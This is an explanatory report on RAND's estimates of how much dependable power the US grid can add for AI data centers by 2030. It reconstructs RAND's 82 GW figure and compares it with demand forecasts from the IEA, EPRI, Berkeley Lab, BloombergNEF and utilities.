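# RAND's estimates of how much more power the US grid can supply for AI by 2030

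## What did RAND study, and what does a reader need to know about the grid?

RAND, a nonprofit research institution, has published reports since 2025 on how much more electricity the US power system can dependably supply by 2030, as demand grows from AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. RAND estimates that power plants and batteries already planned will add about 82 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) of dependable capacity, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). Reforms to permits, grid connections, transmission and backup generation could add 92 to 297 GW, according to RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026). RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares 22 sites and ranks the Stargate and Pantex sites in Texas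 and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri highest.

*The Arithmetic of Availability*, from the Niskanen Center, puts peak US power demand at about 760 GW, so an additional 82 GW would equal about 11 percent of that peak. TechRepublic points out that RAND is estimating the capacity the system can deliver, which AI would share with homes, factories and electric cars.

### The reports and who paid for them

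RAND's interest in the question is partly strategic. In a February 2025 newsletter, it warned that American companies unable to find enough power might have to move AI infrastructure abroad, which would weaken the country's competitive position and increase the risk of intellectual property theft.

The series began with van Soest, Park and colleagues' *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (2025), the source of the 82 GW figure. RAND published a summary of it on April 29, 2026. The title and year come from the University of Pennsylvania's library catalogue, which credits Henri van Soest, Hye Min Park, Austin Smidt, David Gill, Robin Wang, Kelly Klima and Aisha Najera. The entry repeats several of these names, so the list may be incomplete. A video page on systems-analysis.ru gives a different title, *Assessing the Additional Power Requirements of Artificial Intelligence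 in the United States*, to what is evidently the same study. The catalogue is the more reliable source, though it is not RAND's own record.

The second report, *Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030*, covers the barriers to new capacity. Ismael Arciniegas Rueda wrote it with six colleagues, including van Soest, all of whom are also listed in the catalogue entry for the first report. RAND announced it in a November 2025 newsletter that already included the range of 92 to 297 GW, and published a summary on June 10, 2026. The third report, on sites, came out on March 12, 2026.

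Two related publications are separate from the series. In December 2025, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues advised the US Department of Energy in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* that making better use of existing plants and lines was the most practical course before 2030. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, published on June 25, 2026, examines whether shortages of electrical equipment could hold back the new capacity.

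Readers who see the figures in the 2026 summaries could easily mistake them for 2026 estimates. In a September 2025 commentary, RAND (2025) calculated that developers could add 26 GW by completing more of their planned projects, which would bring "net available capacity" to about 58 GW. (Net available capacity is RAND's measure of dependable new capacity after allowing for cancelled projects, retirements and reliability.) Without the extra 26 GW, the figure would be about 32 GW, very close to the 33 GW that projects on the public grid contribute to the 82 GW total. The two numbers probably come from the same calculation. If so, the project data behind them are from the summer of 2025 at the latest.

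RAND says its Center on AI, Security, and Technology started both the site report and the equipment report on its own initiative and paid for them with operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants. The center was formed in October 2025 from two older ones. RAND also says that all its research reports go through rigorous peer review. Reviewers can catch a bad method or an arithmetic error, but they can't know how many planned power plants developers will finish by 2030, and much of the 82 GW figure depends on that number.

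### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which electricity flows, and energy is the total amount that flows over a period. A data center running steadily at 1 GW uses 1 gigawatt-hour of energy every hour, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, thousands of gigawatt-hours) over the 8,760 hours in a year.

Forecasts of AI's electricity use are often given as the total energy used in a year. TechRepublic reports that the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Spread evenly over the year, that is a rise from about 55 GW to about 108 GW. But an annual total is little help in judging whether a grid can meet demand on a particular evening. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and batteries can store only a limited amount of electricity for later. So planners build for peak demand, the most power that customers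 draw at once.

This is why some people say the grid has plenty of room while others say it is nearly full. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, puts average grid utilization at around 40 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Study Says Grid Can Handle AI Power Surge*. Most of the unused capacity is available outside peak hours. S&P Global's *Navigating US Data Center Energy Demand* gives a surplus of only about 70 GW nationwide during the most constrained hours.

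A new data center reduces such a surplus by adding to peak demand. Suppose a region's customers draw 10 GW at the peak, on a hot August evening, and its plants can dependably supply 11.5 GW. The extra 15 percent is the region's reserve margin, which protects against breakdowns and unusually bad weather. If a new data center draws 1 GW around the clock, the peak rises to 11 GW and the margin shrinks to about 4.5 percent.

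Whether that is enough depends on the margin that planners consider safe. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, expresses the comparison as a subtraction:

$$\Delta M = M^{\text{ant}} - M^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $M^{\text{ant}}$ is the reserve margin that planners anticipate and $M^{\text{ref}}$ is the reserve margin they aim for. If the reference margin is 15 percent, the example region has gone from zero to about −10.5 percentage points. To get back to zero, it needs 12.65 GW of dependable supply, 1.15 GW more than it has. A 1 GW customer therefore requires more than 1 GW of new capacity, because the reserve has to grow with the load.

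### Nameplate and accredited capacity

Suppose a developer offers the region a solar farm with a nameplate capacity of 4 GW, the most it can produce under ideal conditions. Because of nights, clouds and short winter days, its output over a year averages a quarter of that, or 1 GW. It therefore generates 8.76 TWh a year, as much energy as the data center uses.

It isn't solved in August, though, because the peak arrives as the sun goes down. Planners therefore credit each plant only with the part of its nameplate capacity that they can count on when the grid is under most strain. This is its accredited capacity. If they credit the solar farm with 10 percent, it counts for 0.4 GW and the region is still 0.75 GW short. Closing the whole gap of 1.15 GW would take 11.5 GW of solar panels on those terms, or a bit over 1.4 GW of gas plants credited at 80 percent. (The percentages are made up for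 the example. Real ones differ between regions, and planners revise them.)

A battery can charge at noon and discharge in the evening. RAND lists battery storage and gas among the projects with high "capacity accreditation factors", its name for these percentages, and argues for connecting such projects first.

The difference between the two measures affects how much capacity costs. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay for capacity that will be available when needed. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for the 2024/2025 delivery year to $14.7 billion for the next. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) attributes the increase to a new accreditation method, plant retirements and growing demand. Changing how planners count the same plants can make a region appear to have less capacity.

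### Two sides of the meter

The plants and batteries described so far are front-of-the-meter (FTM), meaning they feed the public grid. A customer can also install generation or storage on its own site, behind the meter (BTM), and draw less power from the grid.

In the example, the data center's owner might install gas turbines that supply 0.6 GW. The computers still use 1 GW, but only 0.4 GW comes from the public grid, so the region's peak rises to 10.4 GW instead of 11 GW. For the planner this is nearly as good as a new power plant, which is why RAND includes such equipment in its total. TechRepublic reports that 49 GW of the 82 GW is behind the meter.

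The turbines relieve the grid only while they run. If they fail on the August evening, when demand peaks, either the data center cuts its consumption or the public grid must supply another 0.6 GW. Behind-the-meter capacity is therefore dependable to the extent that its owner maintains it, keeps it fueled and runs it at the peak, and the grid operator may have little control over any of that.

### Getting connected, and where

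Before a power plant or large data center can join the grid, it must go through interconnection, the process of study, approval and construction. Plants wait for it in a queue, and only about 13 percent of the capacity that enters the American queues is completed, according to *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*. This low completion rate is the main reason to distrust any total of announced projects.

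Large customers have a similar wait. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a study of how data centers get and use power, describes the usual procedure. The developer notifies the grid operator, the two work out a plan, and they reach an agreement, traditionally on a first-come, first-served basis. To check for spare capacity, the operator generally subtracts the load it has already allocated to others from the load that lines and substations can carry without overheating.

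Say a substation can carry 3 GW and the operator has promised 2.5 GW of it to other customers. Only 0.5 GW is left, so the operator refuses to connect a 1 GW data center, even if its owner is willing to drop to 0.5 GW during the few hours a year when the other customers use their full allotment. The alternative is to build more lines and transformers, but that takes longer than building a data center, so some developers have ended up with a finished building and no grid connection.

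No single operator runs the American grid. It is divided into regions, each with its own rules and its own surplus or shortage of power. ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, matters most for RAND's figures. Developers there can connect new plants faster than in most other regions, and GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) attributes this partly to an approach called "connect and manage". Elsewhere, a new plant may have to wait for upgrades to the lines that will carry its output. In Texas, it can connect sooner but must cut production when the lines are full. ERCOT's market is also "energy-only", meaning that it pays plants for the electricity they sell and holds no auction like PJM's to pay them for being available.

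Few lines connect ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas, to its neighbors, so a new plant there can supply almost no power to a data center in Virginia. A national total is therefore a weak guide to how much power is available in any one region. According to TechRepublic, RAND found that most of the planned front-of-the-meter additions are in ERCOT, while some other regions could see little growth or even a net loss once old plants retire.

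### Why round-the-clock demand is hard to serve

Data centers are expensive, so their owners try to run them day and night at close to full capacity. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this practice and says a single new data center can need as much as 1 GW of constant power. If electric cars draw 1 GW at three in the morning, they use capacity that would otherwise stand idle and add nothing to the evening peak. A data center that needs 1 GW around the clock also draws it at the peak, so planners must find capacity for all of it.

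When so much demand is concentrated in one place, a large share of it can disappear at once. TechRepublic, citing Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that a voltage disturbance in Northern Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect simultaneously in July 2024. The grid suddenly had 1.5 GW more supply than demand, and operators had to make emergency adjustments. Grid operators therefore have to plan for suddenly losing that much demand, as well as for supplying it.

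How much new capacity a data center requires depends a good deal on the kind of service its owner will accept. Firm load is demand that the grid must serve at all hours, while a customer with curtailable service accepts cuts when power is short. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* treats the choice between firm service, curtailable service and dedicated generation as the central question in connecting very large loads. If the data center in the example could go without grid power for the 50 hours a year when the region's supply is tightest, or less than 0.6 percent of the time, the region might need few or no new plants to serve it. RAND's estimate assumes that data center loads are firm and inflexible, so it excludes this possibility.

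## How does RAND get from 300 GW of plans to 82 GW?

According to TechRepublic, RAND starts with 300 GW of nameplate capacity planned by 2030, of which 151 GW is in front of the meter and 149 GW is behind it. RAND then adjusts for cancelled projects, retirements and reliability, which leaves 33 GW in front of the meter and 49 GW behind it, or 82 GW in all. That is about 22 percent of the planned front-of-the-meter capacity, 33 percent of the behind-the-meter capacity and 27 percent of the total.

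To get the 22 percent, RAND allows for planned plants that developers won't finish, counts each finished plant at less than its nameplate capacity, and subtracts old plants that are due to close. A region could therefore complete every project on its list and still end up with less dependable capacity than it started with.

### The deductions on the public grid

RAND's September 2025 commentary estimates how much capacity a change in each deduction would add, which helps to separate them. It estimates that delaying half of the scheduled gas and coal plant closures would add 22 GW of available capacity, so all the closures together should remove about 44 GW. If 33 GW is left after that subtraction, the new plants must contribute about 77 GW of dependable capacity, or 51 percent of 151 GW.

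RAND's completion rates must apply to a pool of projects much larger than 151 GW. Using interconnection queue data, RAND calculates that raising all completion rates by one percentage point would add 5 GW, but 1 percent of 151 GW would add only 1.5 GW even if planners credited every plant in full. At 51 percent accreditation, 5 GW of dependable capacity corresponds to about 10 GW of nameplate capacity. If 10 GW is 1 percent of the pool, the pool is about 1,000 GW, and the 151 GW is the roughly 15 percent that RAND expects developers to complete.

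Written as a formula, the calculation for the public grid would be:

$$N = a \times c \times Q - R$$

Here $Q$ is the nameplate capacity of all the projects in the pool, $c$ is the share that developers complete, $a$ is the average accreditation of the completed plants, and $R$ is the accredited capacity of the plants that retire. With the numbers filled in:

$$0.51 \times 0.15 \times 1{,}000 - 44 \approx 33 \text{ GW}$$

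This is a reconstruction, and RAND may have arranged the steps differently. It fits four unknowns to four published figures, so the match proves little by itself. Two outside figures support it. The video timeline on systems-analysis.ru lists a chapter on 1,000 GW of planned projects, followed by one called "The Great Shrinkage". The 15 percent completion rate is also close to the 13 percent that *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* gives for American queues as a whole.

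If the reconstruction is right, the 151 GW already excludes cancelled projects, and TechRepublic is wrong to list completion rates among the later deductions. The "300 GW of plans" would then be a much more realistic figure than the total of everything developers have proposed. RAND's commentary gives no equivalent figures for behind-the-meter projects, so the 149 GW can't be checked the same way.

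Small errors in the completion rate have a large effect on the net gain. If developers finish 13 percent of the pool instead of 15 percent, new plants add about 67 GW instead of 77 GW. Retirements still remove 44 GW, so the net gain falls by almost a third, from 33 GW to 23 GW.

The estimate could also be too low, because completion rates come from past applications, many of them speculative, and projects close to construction should do better than average. RAND estimates that policies favoring such projects, for example those with final agreements for construction services, could deliver up to 63 GW of available capacity if completion rates were as high as possible.

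### A solar farm and a gas plant

The same steps give very different results for different kinds of plant. Suppose developers have applied to connect a solar farm and a gas plant, each with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts (MW), or 1 GW, in PJM, the eastern grid region.

This illustrative example applies the reconstruction's 15 percent completion rate to both plants, but RAND probably varies the rate, since it refers to "completion rates" in the plural. The accreditation values are PJM's published figures for the 2025/2026 delivery year. They are for solar panels that turn to follow the sun and for combined-cycle gas plants, which use their exhaust heat to generate extra power.

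| Step | Solar farm | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity in the application | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Average left after cancellations, at 15 percent | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| PJM accreditation | 14 percent | 79 percent |
| Average dependable capacity | 21 MW | 119 MW |

The 150 MW is an average over many applications, most of which never result in a plant. If developers build both of these plants, the solar farm counts for 140 MW and the gas plant for 790 MW.

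Now suppose a 1,000 MW coal plant closes nearby. PJM credited coal with 84 percent of its capacity, so the region loses 840 MW. On these averages, developers would have to apply to build 40 such solar farms, or seven such gas plants, to replace it, so a region with a long queue of projects can still lose capacity.

Batteries fall between the two. PJM credits a four-hour battery at 59 percent, which explains RAND's interest in them. RAND estimates that adding storage to all solar and wind projects could unlock up to 30 GW between 2025 and 2030, and that connecting batteries, gas plants and other highly accredited projects first could add as much as 64 GW. Both estimates rely on new batteries, so their sum would probably count some equipment twice.

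PJM's values also allow a rough check of the 51 percent average. At the end of 2023, US queues held a little over 1,000 GW of solar, about as much storage, more than 360 GW of wind and 79 GW of gas. With wind at PJM's 35 percent, that mix averages about 37 percent. At that average, 151 GW of new plants would yield 56 GW of dependable capacity, leaving only 12 GW after retirements.

RAND presumably expected developers to complete a mix with more gas and batteries, or used higher accreditation values than PJM's. Either choice could be reasonable, since accreditation values differ between regions and the queues have changed since 2023. But the difference is about 21 GW, nearly two-thirds of the front-of-the-meter total, so the accreditation values are the first thing to check in RAND's estimate.

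### Old plants that stay open

Retirements offset more than half of what new plants contribute, and estimates of how many plants will close vary widely. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security* (2025) puts the loss much higher than RAND does. According to Energymagz, the department concluded that significant outages could follow if 104 GW of firm generation (plants that can run when operators need them) retires by 2030 without timely replacement.

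Part of the gap between RAND's 44 GW of closures and the 104 GW figure comes from the units. RAND's figure is accredited capacity, which at PJM's value for coal corresponds to about 52 GW of nameplate capacity, still only half of 104 GW. If all 104 GW closed, the grid would lose about 87 GW of accredited capacity, using the same conversion. New plants would add only 77 GW, so the front-of-the-meter total would be about −10 GW.

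Closures on that scale are unlikely, partly because the department has been ordering plants to stay open. In May 2025 it used its emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units of the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania from closing. Together they can generate about 2 GW. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department has renewed both. In December 2025 it issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado.

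RAND published its estimate for retirements in September 2025, so it can't reflect the December orders and may not reflect the earlier ones. The 82 GW is therefore probably a little too low in this respect. Keeping 2 GW of old plants open adds less than 2 GW of dependable capacity, which is less than a tenth of the 22 GW that RAND associates with delaying half of all retirements. Each order also lasts only 90 days, so the department would have to keep renewing them until 2030 for the plants to count in that year. Planners who have to guarantee supply several years ahead can't rely much on such short orders.

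A lasting extension is more useful. RAND cites California's decision to keep certain gas and nuclear plants running, which brought short-term relief. RAND also says planners must weigh the environmental and health effects of running old plants for longer. In their advice to the Department of Energy, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues name the Rockport Plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site for expanding supply. They estimate it could provide 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030, about twice the capacity covered by the May 2025 orders.

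### Why equipment behind the meter counts

The 49 GW behind the meter is 60 percent of RAND's total. RAND counts it because it reduces what customers draw from the public grid at the peak, as in the earlier example of a data center with its own gas turbines. Equipment at homes and businesses has a similar effect, although it helps data centers less directly.

If a house draws 5 kilowatts on a hot evening and its owner installs a battery that supplies 3 of them, the house takes only 2 kilowatts from the grid. The power plants that supplied the other 3 can then serve other customers. About 330,000 such houses would free 1 GW.

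A data center in the same region can use that gigawatt only if the lines and substations in between can carry it, and often they can't. Freeing up power in homes across thousands of streets doesn't add capacity at the one substation that serves the data center. If the data center is in a different region, the freed power also has to cross the lines between the regions, which may already be full at peak demand.

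Generators at a new data center, by contrast, serve demand that didn't exist before. They reduce how much power the data center needs from the grid, but they don't free any for other customers. How much of the 49 GW could support growth elsewhere therefore depends on where the equipment is installed.

RAND discounts this equipment heavily. Its survival rate is 33 percent, compared with about 51 percent of the 151 GW of new plants on the public grid. The public grid's overall rate is only 22 percent because it also includes the loss of old plants. The lower rate for new equipment behind the meter would make sense if much of it is rooftop solar, which produces little on a summer evening, or if RAND expects some owners not to run their generators when the grid needs them.

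Comparing the 82 GW with a demand forecast can count some solar panels and batteries twice. The 82 GW includes them, but utilities often subtract rooftop solar and other on-site generation from their forecasts to show how much the grid itself will have to supply. A fair comparison would set the full 82 GW against customers' total demand, or only the 33 GW against what they draw from the grid.

### Why 82 GW is not power left over for AI

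RAND doesn't appear to subtract other customers' demand growth. In the reconstruction, new plants minus retirements already come to 33 GW, which leaves no room for another large deduction. TechRepublic warns that the 82 GW is not "power left over for AI", and RAND describes the capacity that reforms could add as power for data centers "and other growing loads".

Those other loads could use most of it. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) divides the forecast growth in demand from 2025 to 2030 into about 90 GW for data centers and 70 GW for everything else, including 30 GW for industry and manufacturing and 10 GW for oil, gas and mining. With a reserve margin of 15 percent, 70 GW of growth requires 80.5 GW of dependable capacity. That is nearly the whole of RAND's 82 GW before a single new data center connects. (The grid also has some surplus today, which the 82 GW leaves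 out.)

Estimates of AI's share of the growth differ. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, attribute roughly 55 percent of utilities' forecast growth to data centers. RAND attributes nearly 75 percent of projected growth to uses other than AI, according to Energy Central's *The Cost of Misforecasting*, which mentions electric cars, heat pumps and factories returning to the United States. The estimates may differ partly because many data centers mainly store files or run ordinary business software rather than AI. Under either estimate, a large share of the growth comes from customers unrelated to AI, who will draw on the same 82 GW.

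### Where the capacity is

Regional differences make the national total even less useful. ERCOT has most of the planned front-of-the-meter additions, and some other regions could lose capacity, so the 33 GW is net of any losses. If ERCOT gained 40 GW and the rest of the country lost 7 GW (made-up numbers), the total would still be 33 GW, but a developer in Ohio might find less power available than before.

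ERCOT's lead comes partly from its higher completion rate. About 30 percent of the projects that applied to connect there between 2000 and 2018 eventually started operating, compared with 12 percent in California. RAND therefore counts a larger share of proposed capacity in Texas than in most other places.

Texas can share very little of what it gains. The continental United States has three main grids, the Eastern, the Western and ERCOT's. Each grid's alternating current is synchronized internally but not with the others, so operators have to convert power to direct current and back to move it between grids. GridLab points out that ERCOT has only limited connections that can do this.

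Regions within the Eastern grid can share power more easily, but they too depend on the lines between them. Energymagz describes a study of the southern part of PJM, which found that the area could reduce its risk of shortages by raising its import capacity from 9 GW to 13 GW. A surplus elsewhere in the Eastern grid could supply those imports.

ERCOT is also likely to need its new capacity to meet its own demand growth. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites a projection that peak demand there will rise from 94.7 GW in 2026 to 154.1 GW in 2035, with data centers contributing 23 GW of the 59 GW increase. Howland (2026) reports in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* that, according to the consulting firm ICF, neither ERCOT nor PJM has spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027. If ICF is right, ERCOT will have little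 capacity for new customers late in the decade, even though it is the region with the largest additions.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, are more optimistic about Texas. They divide the electricity demand they project for each region's data centers in 2030 by the region's projected generation capacity. The result is below 0.10 for Texas and between 0.20 and 0.30 for Virginia. They suggest that a region above 0.25 may need new transmission lines or extra supply to meet peak demand.

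However, the ratio leaves out all other customers, so a region can score well even if factories and air conditioners use all the electricity it generates. The ratio is good evidence that data centers take up a larger share of Virginia's power system than of Texas's, but it can't show whether Texas will have power to spare. ICF's warning about 2027 is more relevant to that question.

A single project can greatly increase demand on a local grid. In Indiana, one AI campus accounts for a rise in peak demand from 2.8 GW to more than 7 GW, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*. That increase of at least 4.2 GW would absorb all the capacity that Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues hope to get from Rockport, also in Indiana, and equals about an eighth of the 33 GW that RAND expects the public grid to gain nationwide. According to the same paper,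 developers can connect a data center within one or two years, but transmission projects usually take longer, so demand can rise well before new lines bring in power from elsewhere.

Crowding data centers together causes problems even where there is enough power. In July 2024, 60 data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid. Data centers switch automatically to batteries and backup generators when the voltage wavers, to protect their computers, and these were so close together that the same disturbance reached them all.

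When the 60 data centers dropped off the grid after a local change in voltage, the immediate problem was a surplus of power, so more power plants would not have helped. TechRepublic treats the event as a problem of stability and concentration rather than evidence of a national shortage of generation. If the data centers had been spread across several states, the voltage change would have reached only a few of them. RAND's net available capacity measures whether supply can meet peak demand, so a region can have plenty of it and still struggle to keep the grid steady when a cluster of data centers drops off.

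## Would 82 GW be enough for AI?

Whether 82 GW would be enough depends largely on how fast demand grows, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In a September 2025 commentary, RAND warned that AI alone may need more electricity by 2030 than the net capacity of the US grid can provide. The warning probably refers to the roughly 32 GW that RAND then expected from the public grid, so it doesn't establish that the full 82 GW would fall short.

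### What the demand forecasts measure

RAND researchers estimated in February 2025 that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, according to RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025). The 2030 figure is one of the largest estimates and also one of the oldest. The International Energy Agency's more recent projection for all the world's data centers averages only 108 GW, according to TechRepublic. RAND's figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it isn't directly comparable with the 82 GW because it covers worldwide demand, while the 82 GW covers only US supply.

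In *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) at EPRI, the power industry's nonprofit research institute, project that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate 11.8 percent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

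The energy research firm BloombergNEF expects the US to have 118 GW of installed data center capacity in 2030 (*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). That is about 71 GW more than the 47 GW Utility Dive (2026) reports for the end of 2025. The 90 GW of data center growth mentioned earlier is the sum of utilities' forecasts, which Wilson, Meyer and colleagues compiled for the consulting firm Grid Strategies in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (2025).

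| Forecast | Covers | Power in 2030 | Increase in power | Energy used in 2030 | Increase in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2025 | World, AI only | 327 GW | – | – | – |
| International Energy Agency, in TechRepublic | World, all data centers | – | – | 950 TWh | 465 TWh from 2025 |
| EPRI (Wilson and colleagues) | US, all data centers | – | – | 9–17% of US electricity, about 390–800 TWh | – |
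| Berkeley Lab (Smith and colleagues) | US, all data centers | 148 GW of grid connections | 104 GW from 2024 | 649 TWh (521–843) | 457 TWh from 2024 |
| BloombergNEF | US, all data centers | 118 GW installed | 71 GW from end of 2025 | About 12% of US electricity | – |
| Utilities, compiled by Grid Strategies (Wilson and colleagues) | US, all data centers | – | 90 GW at peak from 2025 | – | – |

Berkeley's and BloombergNEF's totals are 30 GW apart but correspond to nearly the same amount of electricity. Over a year, 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues double this to 148 GW because they assume that data centers, which need backup equipment and room for maintenance, use only half of the connection capacity they request. BloombergNEF counts installed capacity instead and expects it to use about 12 percent of US electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its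 US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). Based on Berkeley's figures for total US electricity use, that share is also an average of about 75 GW.

Planners need to know the peak demand, which lies between the average and the installed capacity. Grid Strategies' Wilson and colleagues cite a load factor of 82 percent for large data centers served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, meaning that their average draw was 82 percent of their peak. At that load factor, Berkeley's increase of 457 TWh would add about 64 GW to peak demand, or between 46 and 91 GW across its full range. The utilities' 90 GW is therefore near the top of Berkeley's range.

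AI accounts for only part of this. BloombergNEF assigns roughly half of US data center capacity to training and running AI models, which would be about 59 GW in 2030. Using a different method, EPRI estimated that AI could need a similar amount, 50 GW, in the United States by 2030 (Behr, 2025, *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants*).

The growth is also uneven. EPRI expects data centers to use 41 to 59 percent of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from 25 percent, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

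### Why the methods disagree

Berkeley starts from computer equipment. Its researchers use sales data and forecasts to estimate how many machines will be running, multiply by the power each one draws, and add the electricity for cooling and other building systems. In simplified form:

$$E = \text{PUE} \times 8{,}760 \times \sum_i n_i\,p_i$$

$E$ is the electricity used in a year, $n_i$ is the number of machines of type $i$, and $p_i$ is the average power each one draws. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the building's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use.

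Small changes in the inputs shift Smith and colleagues' estimate considerably. If AI chips last four years instead of five, fewer are running in 2030 and the estimate falls from 649 to 590 TWh. If machines that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle, it rises to 782 TWh. The sales data are also uncertain. In recent datasets, the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 fell by as much as half while projected revenue rose, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. For lack of better data, the researchers also assume that every custom AI chip sold worldwide goes to the United States.

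Most importantly, forecasts based on chips don't model limits on the power supply, so they estimate how much electricity AI companies would use if they could get it.

BloombergNEF has used both approaches. Its main forecast, 118 GW in 2030, starts from announced data centers and allows for the difficulty of building and powering them. Its chip-based scenario is 42 GW higher in 2030, at about 160 GW, and 63 GW higher in 2033. BloombergNEF attributes that gap to energy constraints. This makes the main forecast a flawed test of whether there is enough power, because it already excludes some of the data centers that a power shortage would prevent.

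Forecasts based on announced projects also change whenever developers announce more. Between December 2025 and July 2026, BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52 percent, mainly because the list of announced projects had grown by 101 GW. Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest projects, and those 52 projects have a combined capacity of 87 GW.

Utilities base their demand forecasts on requests from customers in their own territories. A developer can approach several utilities about one data center, and each may include the project in its forecast. Few utilities account for shortages of generation or transmission. Their combined forecasts also imply that new demand will have a load factor of 96 percent. Grid Strategies' Wilson and colleagues attribute this partly to poor forecasting of large customers, since some utilities appear to assume that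 data centers always run close to their maximum.

As a result, forecasts of installed capacity in 2030 differ by up to about 100 GW. S&P, for instance, expects more than 180 GW, according to Utility Dive.

### Evidence that forecasts run high

Requests for power shrink when customers have to commit money. American Electric Power, which serves 11 states, had 190 GW of possible new demand, but customers had committed to only 24 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for data centers, according to S&P Global (2025). The company's Ohio subsidiary had requests for 30 GW before regulators approved rules requiring customers to pay study and exit fees and prove they were financially viable. Customers then signed new contracts for only 5.6 GW, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*

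Georgia Power's list is even more speculative. The projects on it could add 68 GW by 2032, about four times the utility's historic peak, but more than 60 GW of that would come from early-stage projects with no binding commitment.

Projects that do go ahead tend to arrive late and use less power than their owners requested. ERCOT found that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centers drew only about half of what they had asked for. Its adjusted forecast for 2030 now includes 37 percent of requested load. RMI also cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, which found that construction had not started on more than 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027.

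PJM has already become more cautious. In January 2026 it cut its forecast of peak demand for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). This was partly because PJM vetted data center requests more strictly, but it also changed its economic and electric car forecasts, as the American Public Power Association (2026) explains.

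The supply of chips is another limit. London Economics International calculated in July 2025 that meeting US projections for 2030 would require 90 percent of the world's chips, which it called unrealistic, Utility Dive reports. The firm did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has opposed permits for gas turbines at an AI data center in Memphis. BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 64 percent of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power demand.

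Grid Strategies' Wilson and colleagues estimate that utilities' forecast of 90 GW of data center growth is about 25 GW too high, which would put growth at 65 GW. They base this on outside benchmarks, including a chip-based projection of 65 GW and a database with about 60 GW of scheduled projects. The chip projection dates from mid-2024, which is old for this subject, but it nearly matches the 64 GW of peak growth calculated above from Berkeley's newer data, so a correction of about 25 GW looks reasonable.

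A much larger correction would be hard to defend, because forecasters have also guessed too low. Installed capacity at the end of 2025 was 16 percent higher than BloombergNEF had predicted. The largest error was in Texas, which had 8.9 GW instead of the predicted 7.4 GW. EPRI's latest range for 2030 is 60 percent higher than its previous one.

### After the fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in October and November 2026, which could make data centers harder to finance. So far there is little sign that the companies have changed their building plans. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, November 19, 2026) reported that the International Energy Agency still expected demand to double, with $4 trillion of spending. The agency's count included 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW.

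Three days later, Arshad (2026) reported in *A 'mismatch in timing'* that, according to the insurance broker Howden, data center demand was growing by 19 percent a year and the grid by 2 percent. Large technology companies were turning to their own gas plants.

This is weak evidence about 2030. Forecasters may have done most of their work before the fall, and a company can delay a project for months before anyone outside notices. If JP Morgan's figure for 2027 was right, developers could still postpone a lot of capacity without abandoning buildings already under construction.

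### How much supply do others expect?

The Niskanen Center makes the most direct comparison. It estimates that new plants will provide 118 GW at peak by 2030, while the capacity needed to serve growing demand will rise by 103 to 197 GW. The result could range from a 15 GW surplus to a 79 GW shortfall.

The demand range comes from projections of 33 to 109 GW for data centers, plus 51 GW for everything else. These total 84 to 160 GW, so the center must have added a reserve of about 23 percent. With that reserve, 118 GW is enough as long as data centers add no more than about 45 GW, well below the 64 GW implied by Berkeley's main estimate.

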